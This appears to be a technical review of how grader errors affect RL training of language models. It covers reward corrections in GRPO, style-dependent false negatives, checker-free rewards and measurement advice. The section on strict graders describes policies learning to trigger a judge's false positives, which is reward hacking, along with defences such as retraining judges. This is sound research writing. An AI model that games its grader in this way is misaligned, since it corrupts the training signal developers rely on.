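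One sample of 60 gives only a rough estimate, since chance alone could easily move it to 15% or 24%. Averaging over many training steps would help, as long as the rate changes slowly.

This needs a tenth as many judge calls as rechecking every rejected answer. In a test where false negatives depended on the answer's format, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with the forward correction and 20.4 without it. With real checkers, Cai's corrections raised scores by 1.2 to 2.8 points over rules alone, about as much as rechecking every rejected answer did in the other studies.

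### Corrections in GRPO

Correcting the rewards before running ordinary GRPO has no benefit, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any subtraction or division made by the correction. According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues apply their corrections after this normalization.

El Mansouri and colleagues instead change the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. They calculate how much of the variation in rewards comes from grading errors, subtract it, and use the remainder to estimate the true standard deviation. For example, if half of the responses are correct and a checker rejects 20% of those, GRPO normally gives correct responses an average advantage 1.63 higher than wrong ones. The corrected version increases this gap to 2, the same as with a faultless grader.

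They tested this on school word problems with learned reward models as graders. One grader rejected 39.2% of correct answers and accepted only 2.0% of wrong ones. The table shows the accuracy of a small Qwen model after training with GRPO.

| Method | Grader with mostly false negatives | Grader with both kinds of error |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 72.4% | 76.5% |
| Corrected rewards, ordinary GRPO | 73.1% | 72.8% |
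| Corrected rewards and standard deviation | 75.2% | 79.1% |

El Mansouri and colleagues read the middle row as evidence that correcting the rewards alone does harm. But by their own argument, ordinary GRPO cancels that correction, so the first two rows describe the same method. The difference of almost 4 points between them in the last column is then probably chance, which makes the bottom row's gains of about 3 points less convincing.

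The largest gain, 6.7 points, came from a small Llama model trained with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, the correction only divides every advantage by J. For the grader that rejected 39.2% of correct answers, this gives the reward 1.7 times as much weight relative to the KL penalty. A developer could increase the reward's weight without knowing any error rates. Similarly, Egashira and colleagues describe the correction by Cai and colleagues as effectively a change in learning rate.

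Another result supports this explanation. With artificial errors, the corrected Llama model reached 71.0%, while a run with a faultless grader reached 65.7%. A correction can't give the policy more information than a faultless grader does, so larger updates or chance probably account for the difference. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularization. Comparing it with an uncorrected run that has a weaker KL penalty would help settle this.

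The way they estimated the error rates is also a problem for unusual answers. They set aside 20% of the training questions, took correct answers to them and altered half of those answers to make them wrong. A grader may accept the unaltered answers more readily than a policy's own correct responses, especially if the unaltered answers follow the dataset's usual style.

### One error rate for many styles

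These corrections assume that every correct response has the same chance of rejection. In the earlier example, 5% of correct responses are in an unusual style, and the checker rejects 40% of those but makes no other mistakes. The overall false-negative rate is 2%, so the backward correction divides every reward by 0.98.

| Correction | Average reward, conventional style | Average reward, unusual style |
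|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| One overall rate | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| A separate rate for each style | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Using the overall rate leaves the unusual style slightly further behind the conventional one, so training would still shift the policy towards the conventional style. A correction like this could improve accuracy, as in the test with format-dependent errors, without protecting variety.

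Using a separate rate for each style would solve the problem on average, but the rates are hard to estimate. Among 500 correct rollouts, only 25 would be in the unusual style, and the checker would reject 10 of them. Rechecking 10% of all rejections would find about one of those 10. The program would also need to recognise the style to apply the right rate. If the checker rejected every response in that style, there would be no accepted ones to reward more, so no correction could help.

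Differences between questions cause the same difficulty, because an average error rate is accurate neither for the questions with wrong reference answers nor for the rest. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang trained a model on data in which half of the reference answers were wrong. The forward correction did about as well as ordinary GRPO, and both scored more than 3 points below a model trained on clean data. According to Gupta and Joshi, the correction failed even with the true error rates.

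That experiment used wrong reference answers, so it doesn't show that corrections fail on ordinary false negatives. But corrections can't help on a question where the checker rejects every correct rollout, because the rewards are all equal and remain so after the correction. A second check could make them differ by accepting even one rollout.

Generating more rollouts isn't a reliable substitute for a better grader. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* added false positives and false negatives to the rewards of two small Qwen models and varied the number of rollouts per question. The gap in accuracy caused by these errors remained even with many more rollouts.

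### Rewards without a checker

Some methods need a reference answer but no program or judge to check the model's answer against it. In VeriFree, the policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is the probability that the policy would then give the reference answer. Sound reasoning should make the right answer more likely and so receive a higher reward.

Suppose the reference is π/4, and after some correct reasoning the policy would write 45° 70% of the time, π/4 25% of the time and a wrong answer 5% of the time. VeriFree would give this reasoning a reward of only 0.25, even though it leads to a correct answer 95% of the time. An exact-match checker would give the same average reward, because it would accept only π/4. VeriFree therefore has the same false negatives as exact matching, although its reward varies less from one sample to the next. Gupta and Joshi report that adding equivalent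 answers to the reference helped only slightly.

RLPR, a related method, averages the probabilities of the individual tokens in the reference answer. Multiplying them would give the probability of the whole answer, but one unexpected word lowers an average much less than a product. If a four-token answer has token probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9, the product is 0.07 and the average is 0.7.

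Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, RLPR's reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a judge. This reward could therefore be useful where rules work badly. It requires an extra calculation by the policy but no separate judge.

Both methods still give too little credit to correct paraphrases. A later method, DARL, tries to encourage more diverse answers. Without a checker, it is hard for any such method to decide how far an answer can depart from the reference before it becomes wrong. Reported gains are also hard to compare. According to Gupta and Joshi, the same method gets different scores in different papers because the papers use different graders for the final test.

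### The case for a strict grader

The main objection to a more lenient grader is that a policy can learn to trigger its false positives, as happened with the decimal sums. A judge that accepts 2% of wrong answers at first could accept nearly all of them later, so its initial false-positive rate may be a poor guide to its accuracy later in training.

Applying the rules first doesn't prevent this. Every wrong answer that the rules reject still goes to the judge, so the policy has as many chances to find a weakness as it would with the judge alone.

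*StudyBench* (2026) uses only a strict rule-based checker for training, despite many likely false negatives. The rules accepted 739 of 6,720 answers from a small Qwen model, and a language model judge then accepted 1,753 of the rest. If those verdicts are right, the rules missed 70% of the correct answers. The developers keep the judge for final scoring, where its mistakes can't affect what the policy learns. They assumed the judge would agree with every answer the rules accepted, so they didn't measure how often the rules accept a wrong one.

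The correct answers the checker missed were concentrated in certain answer types, where the judge accepted rearranged formulas and different names for the same unit. The harm from these misses will fall during training only where the policy can learn which form the checker accepts.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But a more accurate judge isn't always safer, as the fine-tuned judge in Huang and colleagues' experiment shows.

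Developers can reduce the risk but not remove it. In another study in the survey, researchers retrained a judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted. The average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, and the retraining prevented all eight collapses caused by them. A new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Egashira and colleagues used a faultless grader for some of the training steps. Using it for one step in ten recovered most of the lost accuracy when false positives had only held accuracy back, but it was needed every second step when they had caused a collapse. In most cases, the policy still learned the trigger, but it also learned to give correct answers. The researchers didn't test this method against false negatives.

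### When is a second opinion worth it?

Strict rules do little harm if they reject only a few correct answers, at about the same rate in every style. Training takes slightly longer, but there is no judge to exploit. The small gain from xVerify suggests this may often be the case for mathematical questions with short answers.

A second opinion is more useful when the rules miss many correct answers or reject one style much more often than others. Of the remedies here, only a second opinion can restore the reward for a particular response without a new rule or reference. Mode replay stores rare solutions for practice, but only after the grader has accepted each one once.

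However, a judge may only slow the loss of a style. In the earlier calculation with a KL penalty, a style that the grader randomly rejected 30% of the time ended up with about 5% of its original odds against the conventional style. If a judge recovered half of those rejections, the style would keep about 22% of its original odds. If the judge had the same bias as the rules, it would recover fewer rejections and protect the style less.

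For most teams, it makes sense to repair the rules and references first, then measure what the checker still misses, and add a judge only if the remaining errors are common or concentrated in one style. A judge that gives direct verdicts looks like the better choice, although the evidence comes mainly from one study. With any judge, the team should be ready to switch back to the rules if the reward and the true accuracy start to diverge.

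### What a team should measure

Most published error rates come from a fixed set of answers, but the policy's answers change during training. The most useful measurement is therefore the false-negative rate for each style, on correct responses from the policy itself. With about 100 correct responses in a style, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. A team should measure this at the start, during training and at the end, along with:

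- **The share of correct responses in each style.** Without it, a team can't tell why a false-negative rate has fallen.
- **The grader's verdicts on old responses.** If a style has disappeared, there are no new rejections to count, but a saved sample from before training will still show whether the grader rejects it.
- **Answers that only the second judge accepted.** New false positives from the judge will appear here first. A sudden rise in their number is a warning, and people should read a sample.
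- **True accuracy next to the training reward.** Huang and colleagues did this by having GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.
- **Questions on which every rollout fails.** A stronger judge can check whether some of the answers were correct, and a person can check whether the reference is wrong.

Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting the checker's version and settings, results from several runs, and both pass@k and single-attempt accuracy. They suggest measuring false positives and false negatives separately, since a combined error rate can stay the same when one rises and the other falls.

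Measuring errors by style takes the most work, because someone has to define the styles and label the responses. A program can detect some styles, such as the language of the answer, its length, or whether it uses degrees or radians. Identifying the method of reasoning usually requires a person or a strong judge, and that judge may misread an unfamiliar method. A team could start with a few problems that have two well-known solutions, write correct answers using each, and check that the grader accepts both.
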